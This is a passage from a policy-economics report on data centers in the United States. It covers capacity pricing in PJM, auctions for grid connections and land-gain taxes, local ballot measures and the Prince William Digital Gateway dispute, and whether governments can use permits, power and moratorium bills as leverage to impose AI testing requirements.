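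For example, Liu and Mays put the normal cost of a new plant in PJM at $5,500 per megawatt-month and the price cap at $8,250. If equipment is so scarce that μ is $5,000, a new plant costs $10,500, and the rule adds $2,250 to what a data center pays. In the model, data center load falls steadily from 5,000 megawatts at a price of zero to none at $29,260. About 3,590 megawatts would come at the capped price and 3,210 under the rule. The 380 megawatts that the rule keeps out are worth less to their owners than the capacity they would use.

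The model suggests that such a rule is worth having only when equipment is very scarce and a cap holds down the price. In milder shortages, the rule doesn't improve overall welfare, but letting data centers count 20 percent of their demand as interruptible does. In severe shortages, the rule can help as much as that flexibility, or more. PJM's price has been at its cap for three auctions and waits for turbines last several years, so PJM may well be short enough of equipment for the rule to help.

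The rule could still hurt PJM's neighbors. If data centers in PJM buy more turbines, fewer are left for plants elsewhere, and investment falls in the model's smaller market. Liu and Mays deliberately gave that market too little capacity to make the effect visible, so their result doesn't forecast how large the effect would be in New York. They also leave out the long run, in which investors may stop trusting a market where governments cap the price while getting new capacity some other way.

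The model's data centers are also willing to pay too little. The most profitable one values a megawatt of capacity at about $350,000 a year, a figure Liu and Mays chose so that PJM's price would reach its cap. IREN's surplus, by comparison, is $1.2 million. An extra $27,000 a year would matter little to a developer earning that much, so the rule would probably deter fewer data centers than the model implies, and those that came would compete harder for turbines.

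The equation also implies that when a data center pays extra because turbines are scarce, the extra money goes to whoever sells the turbines. Households are protected from paying for new plants at the full price, but they don't receive any of that extra money.

### Auctioning connections

The most direct way to collect the rent from a scarce connection is to sell the connection to the highest bidder. The United States has sold radio spectrum licenses this way since 1994, and the Treasury gets the money. In the 1980s, it gave away many cellular licenses by lottery, and speculators who won them resold them to phone companies.

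Suppose a utility can connect two 100-megawatt projects next year, and four developers would pay $120 million, $90 million, $60 million and $40 million for a connection. If the utility auctions the connections and both winners pay the highest losing bid, $60 million, it collects $120 million. Regulators could then require it to credit that money to its other customers, which would come to $80 each for 1.5 million customers. The winners keep $60 million and $30 million of the gain, and the connections go to the developers who value them most.

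The auction might not make data centers much more expensive to build. Developers already pay for early connections when they buy powered land or a company with a place in the queue. If they had to pay the utility for an early connection, they would offer the landowner less.

But connections are much less uniform than spectrum licenses. Spare capacity at one substation may be useful to only two or three developers, who could easily guess each other's bids or agree to keep them low. Rich companies would also outbid a hospital or factory that the region might prefer. A utility could reserve some capacity for other customers, or auction only the right to connect early and still serve everyone eventually at cost.

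A harder problem is that whoever receives the auction money gains from keeping connections scarce. If the money goes to customers instead of shareholders, the utility no longer profits from building slowly, but a state government that came to depend on the revenue would still gain from scarcity. An auction would probably also require changes to state and federal rules that make utilities offer service at cost-based prices without undue discrimination.

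### Taxing land gains

A tax on land gains is meant to capture the same rent after it has reached the landowner. Economists have favored land taxes since long before Henry George argued for them in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), because an owner can't respond by moving the land or producing less of it.

The company that sold Twin Creeks in Northern Virginia received about $530 million more than an ordinary return on its purchase price. A 25 percent tax on that excess would raise about $130 million. Federal capital gains tax may already take part of such a gain, but none of that revenue goes to the county that approved the buildings or to the customers who pay for the grid. Some of the $530 million was a reward for getting the project approved, and a tax that took most of the gain would discourage people from seeking approval for new projects.

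Owners can also respond by waiting to sell. In 1947 Britain imposed a charge equal to the whole increase in land value from permission to build. Landowners then had little reason to sell, and the government abolished the charge in the early 1950s. A lower charge would give owners more reason to sell, though some would still wait, hoping that a later government would repeal it.

A yearly tax on the land's market value removes the reward for waiting, because the owner pays whether or not the land is sold. But it would be very hard on people who want to stay. Ida Huddleston, the Kentucky farmer who refused $33 million, would owe $330,000 a year at a rate of 1 percent. Counties could let owners postpone the tax until they sell or build, although that would restore some of the reward for waiting.

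Local governments can't easily avoid these problems by selling the approval itself. The US Supreme Court requires building permit conditions to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A county can ask a developer to pay for a road the data center needs, but it would have trouble charging $100 million just because the permit is worth that much.

SDC has already paid $615 million for Twin Creeks, so a new tax on the land's full value would fall on a buyer who may have made no unusual profit, while the seller kept the gain. A tax on future increases in value would be fairer to buyers like SDC, but it would not recover the money landowners have already made.

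## How gains and losses shape local politics

A data center can make a few landowners rich while costing each household in the region a few dollars a month. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the small group usually wins such contests because each member has enough at stake to organize. Local ballot measures in the United States produced nearly the opposite result in 2026. By November 13, voters had decided 47 measures on data centers, and 46 of the results limited development, according to McCauley.

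### Why the landowners should have won

On Olson's reasoning, a self-interested person joins a campaign only if

p × B > c,

where B is what the person gains from winning, p is the chance that their effort changes the result, and c is what the effort costs them. The MIT team estimates that a data center's arrival adds almost $4 a month to a household's electricity bill. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 10 percent, preventing that increase is worth about $280. If a few evenings at public hearings cost $100 worth of time, a household should stay home unless it has a better than one-in-three chance of deciding the outcome.

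Landowners have very different financial stakes. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 owners together sold 1,700 acres to the developer QTS, according to Go Lackawanna. Columbia Scanner's *Massive data center buyouts leave some homeowners worried about the future* (2026) puts the price at about $540 million, an average of $5.6 million per owner. Even if half of that only replaced their homes and land, the remaining $2.8 million would justify $100 of effort for a 1-in-28,000 chance of success. "We stuck together, and I think we got a better price," said Doyle Watts, who sold 23 acres.

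But some people who live near the Salem Township site got no offer. Neighbors like these can lose far more than $280 through noise, traffic or a view of transmission towers, so they have good reason to organize too.

Ballot measures also make organizing easy. In Mandan, North Dakota, a petition with just over 700 signatures forced a special election, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). Whalen (2026) reports in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that residents of 21 Ohio municipalities turned to ballot measures, and that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped many local leaders draft the wording. Once a measure is on the ballot, its supporters need only a majority, and voting takes each of them very little effort.

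### Bans, moratoriums and one exception

Voters decided 41 of the measures on November 3. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists five full bans in California, Florida and Ohio, twelve partial bans, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Other measures require a public vote on projects that would use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water.

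Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had earlier targeted the financing. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, 66 percent backed a rule requiring the city to get voters' approval before it creates a tax district worth $10 million or more. Such districts use a project's future property taxes to pay for costs such as its roads and pipes.

The ballot results probably overstate nationwide opposition, because places with organized opponents are the most likely to hold a vote. Some petitions also never reach the ballot. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, couldn't force a referendum on a data center's tax incentives, and the city council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center ordinance instead of sending it to a vote. Still, organizers often collect enough signatures and then lose, so selection alone is unlikely to explain 46 of the 47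 results.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. The mayor opposed the measure, and the regional chamber of commerce joined a group of residents in paying for mailers, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

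Olson would have expected that result, but it is weak evidence of what Harwood residents think of data centers. The measure also covered other industries, and it wouldn't have affected the 280-megawatt campus that Applied Digital was already building there.

Since then, Clarksville, Arkansas, has approved bonds for its data center. Hollis, Maine, will vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium covering data centers as small as 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. Mandan will decide on December 15 whether to ban data centers that would use 25 megawatts or more. Its petition was a response to a $3.4 billion project proposed by Stark Power.

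### What voters object to

Electricity bills are an obvious explanation. In the summer of 2025, 28 percent of respondents to a Heatmap Pro poll blamed data centers for higher electricity prices. *Rising Electricity Rates*, by the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), reports that the figure was 53 percent by early summer 2026. A Pew Research Center survey on home energy costs, published in May 2026, found that 43 percent blamed data centers.

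Blame has grown much faster than the effects researchers have measured. NCEA describes a University of Southern California study in which doubling a utility's data center capacity is associated with a 0.62 percent rise in household prices, or less than $1 a month. However, the study's data end in 2025, so they cover only a few months of PJM's much higher capacity price.

Electricity bills are a poor explanation for many of the local votes, though. Banning a data center does little to lower a town's electricity prices, because the developer can build elsewhere on the same grid.

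People who live near a site have more immediate complaints. *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026) describes Greg Pirio, who lives 200 yards from a Loudoun County data center that runs on eight gas turbines. Pirio has heard a high-pitched whine since early 2025. Vantage, the owner, calls the turbines temporary and has installed thicker soundproofing.

Some towns consider banning data centers before anyone has proposed one, so nuisance can't explain those votes. Ellsworth, Maine, considered a temporary ban before any developer had inquired (Martin 2026, *Ellsworth weighs temporary ban on data center development*). Dover-Foxcroft also considered one, although a data center there was unlikely (O'Connor 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). On November 3, eight Maine towns approved bans, including a permanent one in North Berwick (O'Connor 2026, *8 more Maine towns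 adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). A town with no proposed data center gives up almost nothing by banning them, so some voters may have supported a ban as a precaution.

Secret deals also make people angry. In Stokes County, North Carolina, commissioners rezoned land for a data center before the developer had named a tenant or presented a detailed site plan, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. Residents sued. But developers don't always lose votes over secrecy. Harwood's mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to a local campaigner quoted in Rogelberg's (2026) *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. Harwood then became the one town to reject tighter rules.

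The remaining explanation is that people dislike AI itself. A September 2025 poll found that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). In a UMass Amherst poll published in 2026, only 11 percent would support construction of an AI data center in their community. Opinion probably worsened between the two polls, but the second was specifically about AI, and people who don't support a project don't necessarily oppose it. A pollster could test whether dislike of AI reduces support by asking half the respondents about a "data center" and the other half about an "AI data center."

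People bothered by nuisance and secrecy probably start most of the petitions. The lopsided majorities must also include people who live far from any site, and distrust of AI and the companies behind it seems to explain their votes better than electricity bills do.

### Prince William's Digital Gateway

In Prince William County, Virginia, landowners organized early but still lost. Homeowners along Pageland Lane, beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield, wanted to sell their land for what supporters called the Digital Gateway. Their original request covered 27 parcels and about 802 acres, according to the Prince William County Planning Commission's *Comprehensive Plan Amendment #CPA2021-00004 PW Digital Gateway Plan* (2022). They eventually combined more than 200 properties into a site of about 2,100 acres.

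Data Center Frontier's *Neighbor vs. Neighbor* reports that data center land in the county sold for about $270,000 an acre in 2018 and for $1.5 million to $2.5 million an acre four years later. Most of the homeowners had at least 10 acres, so many could hope to sell for $15 million or more.

The landowners put up signs promising better schools and predicted that the project could bring the county $700 million a year. The county's experts estimated $400 million. In a letter published by Prince William County (2022), the applicants argued that the county was losing ground to Loudoun and that demand was "not guaranteed to last."

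Their opponents were well organized too. They included nearby homeowners, 11 environmental and battlefield groups, and residents trying to protect African American graveyards. One group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, had already spent four years fighting a power line for an Amazon data center.

The county board changed its long-range plan in November 2022 to allow the project, with the planning commission's support. A year later, the commission and county staff both recommended rejecting the three rezonings that QTS and another developer, Compass, needed to build as many as 37 data centers. By then the board's chair, Ann Wheeler, had lost her seat to a candidate who campaigned against unchecked data center growth, but the old board was still in office.

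Prince William County's board of supervisors held the final hearing in December 2023, in a meeting that lasted 27 hours. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley Homeowners* (Raphael, 2026), a motion to postpone the hearing failed five to three, and a motion to reject the rezonings tied four to four. The board then approved the rezonings four to three, with one abstention.

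The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners sued. The American Battlefield Trust and nine residents also went to court, according to the Trust's *Stop the Prince William Digital Gateway and Protect Manassas Battlefield*.

The challengers won because the county didn't give proper notice of the hearing. Virginia law required it to advertise the hearing twice, at least six days apart. The county planned to run the first ad in The Washington Post on November 28, but its clerk missed the deadline to confirm it. The replacement ads started on December 2 and ran only three days apart. Copies of the proposed ordinances also weren't available until five days before the hearing. On March 31, 2026, the appeals court held the rezonings void.

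The missed ad stopped the project, and the change in the board made it very hard to revive. A board that still wanted the project could have advertised properly and voted again, but the new board voted unanimously in April not to appeal, after the county had spent at least $1.6 million defending the rezonings, according to Development Docket (2026). Compass pulled out that month. QTS withdrew its appeal on July 2, according to WTOP News' *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal* (2026).

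By then some landowners had turned against the developer. Mary Ann Ghadban, an early champion of the project, had agreed to sell to QTS if the county approved the rezoning, according to Potomac Local News' *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused* (2026). She and other owners sued to get out of their contracts. They claimed QTS had completed its purchase from only one family and left the others waiting, Quartz (2026) reports. QTS sued them in return.

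### Farmers, utilities and unions

Farmers who want to sell can be valuable allies for a developer, while those who refuse can block a site without winning a vote. Delsia Bare, the daughter of Kentucky farmer Ida Huddleston, was briefly under contract to sell before both women refused, according to Fortune (2026). Bare said she signed partly because she feared the company might use eminent domain, the power to force a sale, and because the developers wouldn't identify themselves.

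Utilities want the new business, but their power lines draw opposition miles from any data center. In Loudoun, the school board refused to let Dominion run a line across its land on the company's preferred route. State regulators then approved a backup route through the Loudoun Valley Estates neighborhood.

Shortly before that decision, the neighborhood donated about 13 acres to the school board, which then prohibited most new transmission lines on school property. Murph reports that this appears to have blocked the second route too. The dispute is headed to the Virginia Supreme Court.

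Building trades unions generally support data centers because construction employs far more people than the finished buildings do. Many of those workers live in other towns, so their unions probably have more influence over governors and legislators than over a local referendum.

Companies that lose a local decision can still go to court, where they don't need a majority of voters. Two companies have sued Loudoun County for denying applications for a data center and a substation (Key, 2026). In New Jersey, Monroe Township is defending its data center ban against a developer's lawsuit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Olson's theory fits lawsuits better, since one company with a billion-dollar project can easily pay for years of litigation.

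### Utility commissions and governors

State elections are a better test of whether voters care about bills, because state officials have real power over electricity prices. In November 2025 Georgians replaced two Republicans on their utility commission with Democrats, who each won more than 60 percent of the vote after campaigning on power costs. Democrats also won the governorships of New Jersey, where Mikie Sherrill had promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs, and Virginia, where Abigail Spanberger had said that data centers should pay their fair share.

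Fortune noted at the time that no exit polls showed whether voters had data centers in mind. Democrats did well in most places that day, so the two governors' races are weak evidence. Georgia's result is stronger evidence because setting power prices is a large part of a commissioner's job, although city elections in Atlanta probably raised Democratic turnout.

A year later, 56 percent of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Whalen reports. But NBC combined AI and data centers in one question, so a voter worried about losing a job to AI could give the same answer as one worried about a power bill.

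Lea Márquez Peterson, an elected utility commissioner in Arizona, said that officials had talked for years about making growth pay for itself and that customers now wanted proof (Howland, 2026, *Arizona’s longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*).

Governors in PJM have acted together because none of them can change the region's capacity price alone. In September 2025 several of them met in Philadelphia to demand more say in how PJM is run, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, threatened to pull his state out. By January 2026 the governors of all 13 states had joined the Trump administration in calling for the emergency auction. They came from both parties and from states with very different numbers of data centers, which suggests that politicians agree more easily on electricity costs than on where to build data centers.

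At least 15 states have also considered moratoriums on data center construction, though Murph reports that almost half of those attempts had failed. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted construction of hyperscale data centers for up to a year.

### Whether sharing the money changes votes

Loudoun has probably shared more data center money with its residents than any other county, and many of them still object. Michael Turner, vice chair of the county board, told Murph that officials used to answer complaints by pointing out that Loudoun's taxes were about 25 percent lower than elsewhere in the Washington area. In March 2025 the board nevertheless voted seven to two to end automatic approval of data centers.

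Prince William's experience was similar. Its budgets projected about $65 million from data centers in fiscal 2020 and about $550 million in fiscal 2027, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Wheeler lost her seat even though she oversaw much of that growth.

Opposition in these cases might have been stronger without shared money, so they don't prove that sharing it has no effect. Lower tax rates are also a poor way to win over the people who object most, because a homeowner 20 miles from the nearest data center gets the same rate as one who lives next to it.

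Whether residents notice a company's payments depends largely on how widely they are spread. Suppose a 100-megawatt project pays $10 million a year, a small part of its $120 million surplus on IREN's terms. If a utility credits the money to 1.5 million customers, each gets less than $7 a year, which few would notice. If the money is split among the 5,000 households nearest the site, each gets $2,000 a year.

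Even large payments can backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss residents about accepting a nuclear waste site near their homes. About 51 percent said they would accept it, but support fell to about 25 percent when the researchers added yearly compensation to the proposal. They argued that the money weakened people's sense of civic duty. Fewer people are likely to see hosting a private data center as a civic duty, so payments might do less harm there. But an offer made after protests begin could still look like a bribe.

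Rogelberg reports that AI companies are now promising benefits to host communities. Researchers could learn much more by comparing votes in towns that receive such offers with votes in similar towns that don't, particularly if companies make the offers before opponents organize.

### Who votes and who pays

People who pay for a data center's effect on electricity prices often have no vote on whether it is built. Loudoun expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers, about $3,000 per resident. The market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of PJM's latest capacity costs to data centers across the region, or a little under $100 for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves. A family in Baltimore helps pay those costs but gets none of Loudoun's tax revenue and has no vote on what Loudoun builds.

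A county can therefore approve a project that leaves residents and electricity customers worse off as a group. Suppose the 100-megawatt project brings its host county $40 million a year in tax and causes $10 million of harm from noise and traffic, for a net gain of $30 million. If it also adds $33 million to capacity costs elsewhere in PJM, residents and customers together lose $3 million. Most of that $33 million goes to power plant owners, so it isn't a loss to the whole economy, but the customers who pay it have no say in the county's decision.

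Counties can turn down projects that could have left everyone better off. If a county has waived most of its tax and would keep only $5 million a year, its residents have good reason to reject the project, even though the developer could pay them another $10 million and still make a large profit.

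## Whether control of power and land gives governments leverage over AI companies

AI companies badly need approval for data centers, so a government that can refuse it could ask for more than money in return. It might, for example, approve a data center only if outside experts can test the models that the company trains there. US governments have used their control of land and power to get payments, limits on noise and protection for household bills, but they have rarely asked for anything that concerns AI itself.

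### How bargaining changes once construction starts

Hold-up is possible because a finished data center can't move. Before construction, the developer of the 100-megawatt project from earlier sections would abandon it if a government demanded more than the project's surplus, which is $120 million a year on the terms IREN got from Microsoft. Once the developer has paid for the buildings and chips, it will keep operating as long as revenue covers the running costs, so a government could in theory take up to $880 million a year before the developer shut the site down.

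The limit is much lower if the owner can move the chips elsewhere. CoreWeave pays Core Scientific about $1.45 million per megawatt a year to house its chips. If similar space were available, the owner would move the chips rather than pay much more than that.

| Situation | Most a government could take each year |
|---|---|
| Before construction, equally good site elsewhere | Almost nothing |
| Before construction, no other site | $120 million |
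| After construction, similar space for rent elsewhere | $145 million, plus the cost of moving |
| After construction, no other site with power | $880 million |

No government could collect $880 million, because its legal power over a project shrinks as its economic power grows. Before approval, a county board can often reject the project. Afterwards, in most states, a developer that has a valid permit and has spent heavily on the project gains a *vested right* to finish it under the old rules. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for officials who oppose data centers, acknowledges that their options are clearest before approval, though some places are finding ways to restrict approved projects.

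Evidence on local restrictions fits this pattern. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, including 534 in 2026. Restrictions were most likely to stop a project if they were adopted within six months of its announcement. Some of those projects may have been weak anyway, but developers that early have usually spent little and have few legal rights to defend.

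A government that demands more money from a finished data center may also damage its reputation with future developers. Suppose a county demands an extra $100 million, and this scares off one future project worth $40 million a year to the county. Over five years, at a 10 percent discount rate, the county loses about $152 million from that project. This is a good reason for the county to keep its word if it wants more data centers, but not if its voters oppose them.

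### Who can impose what

Several public bodies have some control over a data center, and most keep part of it after the building opens.

| Body | What it decides before construction | What it can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| County board or city council | Zoning, building permits, local tax deals | Property tax rates, permission to expand |
| State utility commission | Contract terms, new power plants | Electricity prices, rules for cutting power in a shortage |
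| State environmental agency | Air and water permits | Permit renewals, enforcement |
| State legislature and governor | Tax exemptions, statewide pauses, how much power counties have | Taxes and exemptions |
| FERC | Terms for interstate transmission | Transmission charges and terms |

Of the government bodies that control power and land, only the legislature has broad authority to regulate AI models. A utility commission can order a data center to cut its power use when the grid is short of electricity, but it has no obvious authority to do so because a company skipped a safety test. Commissions generally have to base electricity prices on cost and avoid undue discrimination between customers, and testing a model doesn't change the cost of supplying a data center with power.

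### How companies avoid the pressure

Before a company builds, it can make locations compete for its project. After Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, for instance, the developer switched to air cooling and went ahead outside the city. Companies can also consider building abroad. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, notes that Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers as US constraints tighten. But it finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries, so moving abroad could cause a long delay.

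Many AI companies also rent computing capacity. Microsoft rents from IREN in Texas, and Anthropic and Google have agreed to rent machines at Colossus, the Memphis campus that xAI built. A county that raised IREN's taxes would hurt IREN first, and Microsoft only if their contract let IREN pass on the cost. To influence how Microsoft tests its models, the county would have to persuade IREN to put a testing requirement in the lease. Renting gives an AI company less protection in a shortage, though, because a tenant that loses 200 megawatts may wait years to replace them.

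Long contracts are the usual protection against hold-up. A developer can get a county to fix its tax break for 20 years, or get a utility to commit to serving it before construction starts. Utilities also face hold-up, because a line built for one campus can't be moved either, and this is partly why they demand minimum payments and collateral. But contracts rarely settle everything. Microsoft, for example, is expanding a campus in Wisconsin while it disputes transmission terms that two utilities negotiated without it.

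Local governments often lack the staff and money to use the power they have. An opinion piece in Salon (2026) argues that they are "structurally overmatched" by technology companies, and that politicians who promise "local control" are leaving the hardest decisions to the weakest bargainers. Saline Township, Michigan, for example, rejected a data center campus in 2025, and the developers sued, according to the website Resilience. The township soon settled and let the 1.4-gigawatt project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local needs. That is a one-time payment of about $10,000 per megawatt, less than 1 percent of one year's surplus on IREN's terms.

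### Legal limits on conditions

The US Supreme Court limits what a government can demand in exchange for a building permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if the public could walk across their land. The commission said the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the beach did nothing to restore that view. The court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

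*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. In 2013 the court applied both tests to demands for money. In 2024 it extended them to conditions set by legislation, in a case about a $23,420 traffic fee for a single manufactured home.

Under these tests, a county could probably charge the 100-megawatt project roughly $13 million, the cost of the water plant capacity it would need on its hottest day. The county would have trouble charging $100 million for new schools, because a data center adds almost no pupils.

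These cases may not apply directly to a requirement to test AI models, because such a requirement takes neither land nor money. The bigger obstacle is that counties have only the powers their state gives them, and zoning laws are about the use of land. A model trained in Virginia can cause harm anywhere, but that harm doesn't come from how the land is used, as noise does. If a county rejected a data center over its owner's safety record, a court could well find that the county had no authority to consider that record.

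Developers can agree to more than a county could legally demand, and may do so to avoid a lawsuit or a referendum. A state legislature has much more freedom than a county. It can regulate AI directly and could make compliance a condition of a tax exemption, though federal law might override the AI rules.

### Conditions so far

Payments are the most common condition. Besides the tariffs and taxes described earlier, Arizona set rules in June 2026 for who pays for grid upgrades that data centers need, and halted its data center tax credits for three years, according to ION Analytics (2026). South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that makes large facilities cover their own costs and lets local governments block them, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The piece argues that blanket bans "strip away the leverage communities need to negotiate."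 That is true of a permanent ban, but a temporary one can help a county that doesn't yet know what to ask for.

Prince George's County, Maryland, stopped considering new data center proposals for 180 days while a task force studied the risks and possible revenue. Tech Policy Press reports that St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year pause over fears of water contamination, although the link between data centers and contaminated drinking water needs more research.

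Other conditions require data centers to cut their power use. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, lets the grid operator order new customers of 75 megawatts or more disconnected in an emergency. In August 2025 Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine learning work when demand is high. These deals affect when a company trains or runs its models, but they place no limits on what the models can do.

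Disclosure rules mostly concern infrastructure too. Arizona's new law makes public power suppliers report every quarter on certain very large customers, and Texas makes large customers disclose whether they have applied for power elsewhere in the state. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* goes further, calling for applicants to reveal their water use, noise, emissions, tax breaks and permanent wages, along with every company involved, including shell companies. Naming the companies could help a government that wanted to influence AI companies, since it would first need to know which one would use the building.

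Officials can also lose their jobs over secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council after it backed a $6 billion data center. Rick Belleville, who unseated one of the incumbents, blamed "the way the deal was handled." Drawing on Wyoming's experience, two resource economists argue in *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* (Issues in Science and Technology) that a deal lasts only if residents understand what officials are negotiating for them.

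None of these conditions sets rules for how companies build, test or use AI models. Neither does the White House pledge, which covers power, local jobs and backup generators. The clearest exception was a January 2025 order in which President Biden told agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers on terms that included cooperating with government evaluations of the national security risks of models on those sites. President Trump revoked the order that July, before it had much chance to work. It is still a useful precedent because a government that owns the land can set terms through the lease without relying on zoning.

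### The national moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use data center construction as leverage over AI. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate in March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

The bill covers any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale," which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. At these sites, the bill would block new construction and upgrades and halt any already under way.

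To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws under which

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses; and
- new data centers don't raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, they create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

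At least one of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Passing an AI safety law alone wouldn't restart construction.

The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on new buildings. The bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with better ones counts as an upgrade. If it does, the government would gain leverage over data centers that are already running, because companies replace their equipment about every five years. The bill also bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build in the Gulf instead.

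A Congress willing to require approval of AI products could do so without stopping construction first, but the moratorium would change what happens when Congress can't agree. At present, AI companies can keep building if Congress does nothing. Under the bill they couldn't, so they would have a strong reason to support some kind of AI law. EPRI projects that data center demand will grow by 49 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, or about 8.2 gigawatts a year. After allowing for cooling and electrical losses, that would supply 7.2 gigawatts of computing equipment. At IREN's surplus of $1.2 million per megawatt, delaying one year's worth of construction by a year would cost developers about $8.6 billion, and more for any project already half built.

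AI companies might respond to a moratorium on new data centers by pushing for repeal, since a later law can undo an earlier one. A moratorium would also make existing computing more valuable. Companies that already have large data centers could charge more or keep an advantage over newer rivals, so they might be less eager to end the moratorium than its sponsors hope.

The law firm King & Spalding describes a separate bill that would regulate models directly, by creating a public registry of the most advanced ones and fining companies at least $100,000 a day if they didn't give the National Security Agency access for testing. Keeping a finished 100-megawatt data center idle could cost its owner up to $2.4 million a day. Cutting off power would therefore be a much harsher penalty than the minimum fine, but also much less targeted, because it would affect every model and customer at the site.

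The moratorium bill has made little progress. When Sanders introduced it, the Associated Press thought it was unlikely to advance in either chamber (WRTV, 2026). In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for the House version, wasn't considering a moratorium. At the end of August, both versions were still in committee (LegiScan, 2026).

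The prospects of the bill for a national moratorium improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. On November 17 several House Democrats called for its passage, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the floor (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Frank Pallone, who could become the next chair of Energy and Commerce, had already threatened to halt data center construction unless AI gets guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The current chair, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*).

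The bill expires when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump supports building more data centers and would probably veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Pallone's threat may still help Democrats win a weaker AI law.

### State versions

State bills to pause data center construction are mostly about infrastructure. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) counted 14 states that had considered one by June 2026, and its summaries mention no bill that would make construction depend on AI safety rules. *An act relating to a temporary moratorium on AI data centers* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) would block AI data centers above 100 megawatts until July 2030, but the study it orders covers power, water, noise, land, jobs and electricity prices. Maryland's bill would ban construction until the state passes a law on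 co-locating data centers with power plants, according to The Star (2026). South Carolina's *Data Center Moratorium* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2026) would stop permits until lawmakers create a process for overseeing data centers.

New York's pause is the only statewide one in effect. The legislature passed a moratorium bill in June for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, with protections for household bills and rules on renewable energy and labor (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses environmental permits, according to Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*. The order's threshold is 50 megawatts (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws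 cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

New York regulates AI models through a separate law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Keeping model regulation apart from the rules on building data centers makes each easier to defend in court. It also means that a company's record under the RAISE Act doesn't affect whether it can build.

### Federal and state override

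A higher level of government can take this leverage away. FERC's June 2026 orders left siting and retail prices to the states, but a future commission could claim more authority over connections. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A project on federal land may avoid county zoning, but it still needs electricity.

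In May 2025 the House also voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the Democratic-aligned Center for American Progress Action, argues that the ban would have blocked local limits on AI data centers too. That is less certain, because ordinary zoning rules don't regulate AI models.

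Trump tried again in December 2025, when he signed an executive order calling for a federal law to override state AI rules. The proposed law was supposed to leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms. If Congress passed such a law, states could lose their direct power over AI models but keep much of their power over data centers. A state that then used building permits to regulate models would probably face a lawsuit.

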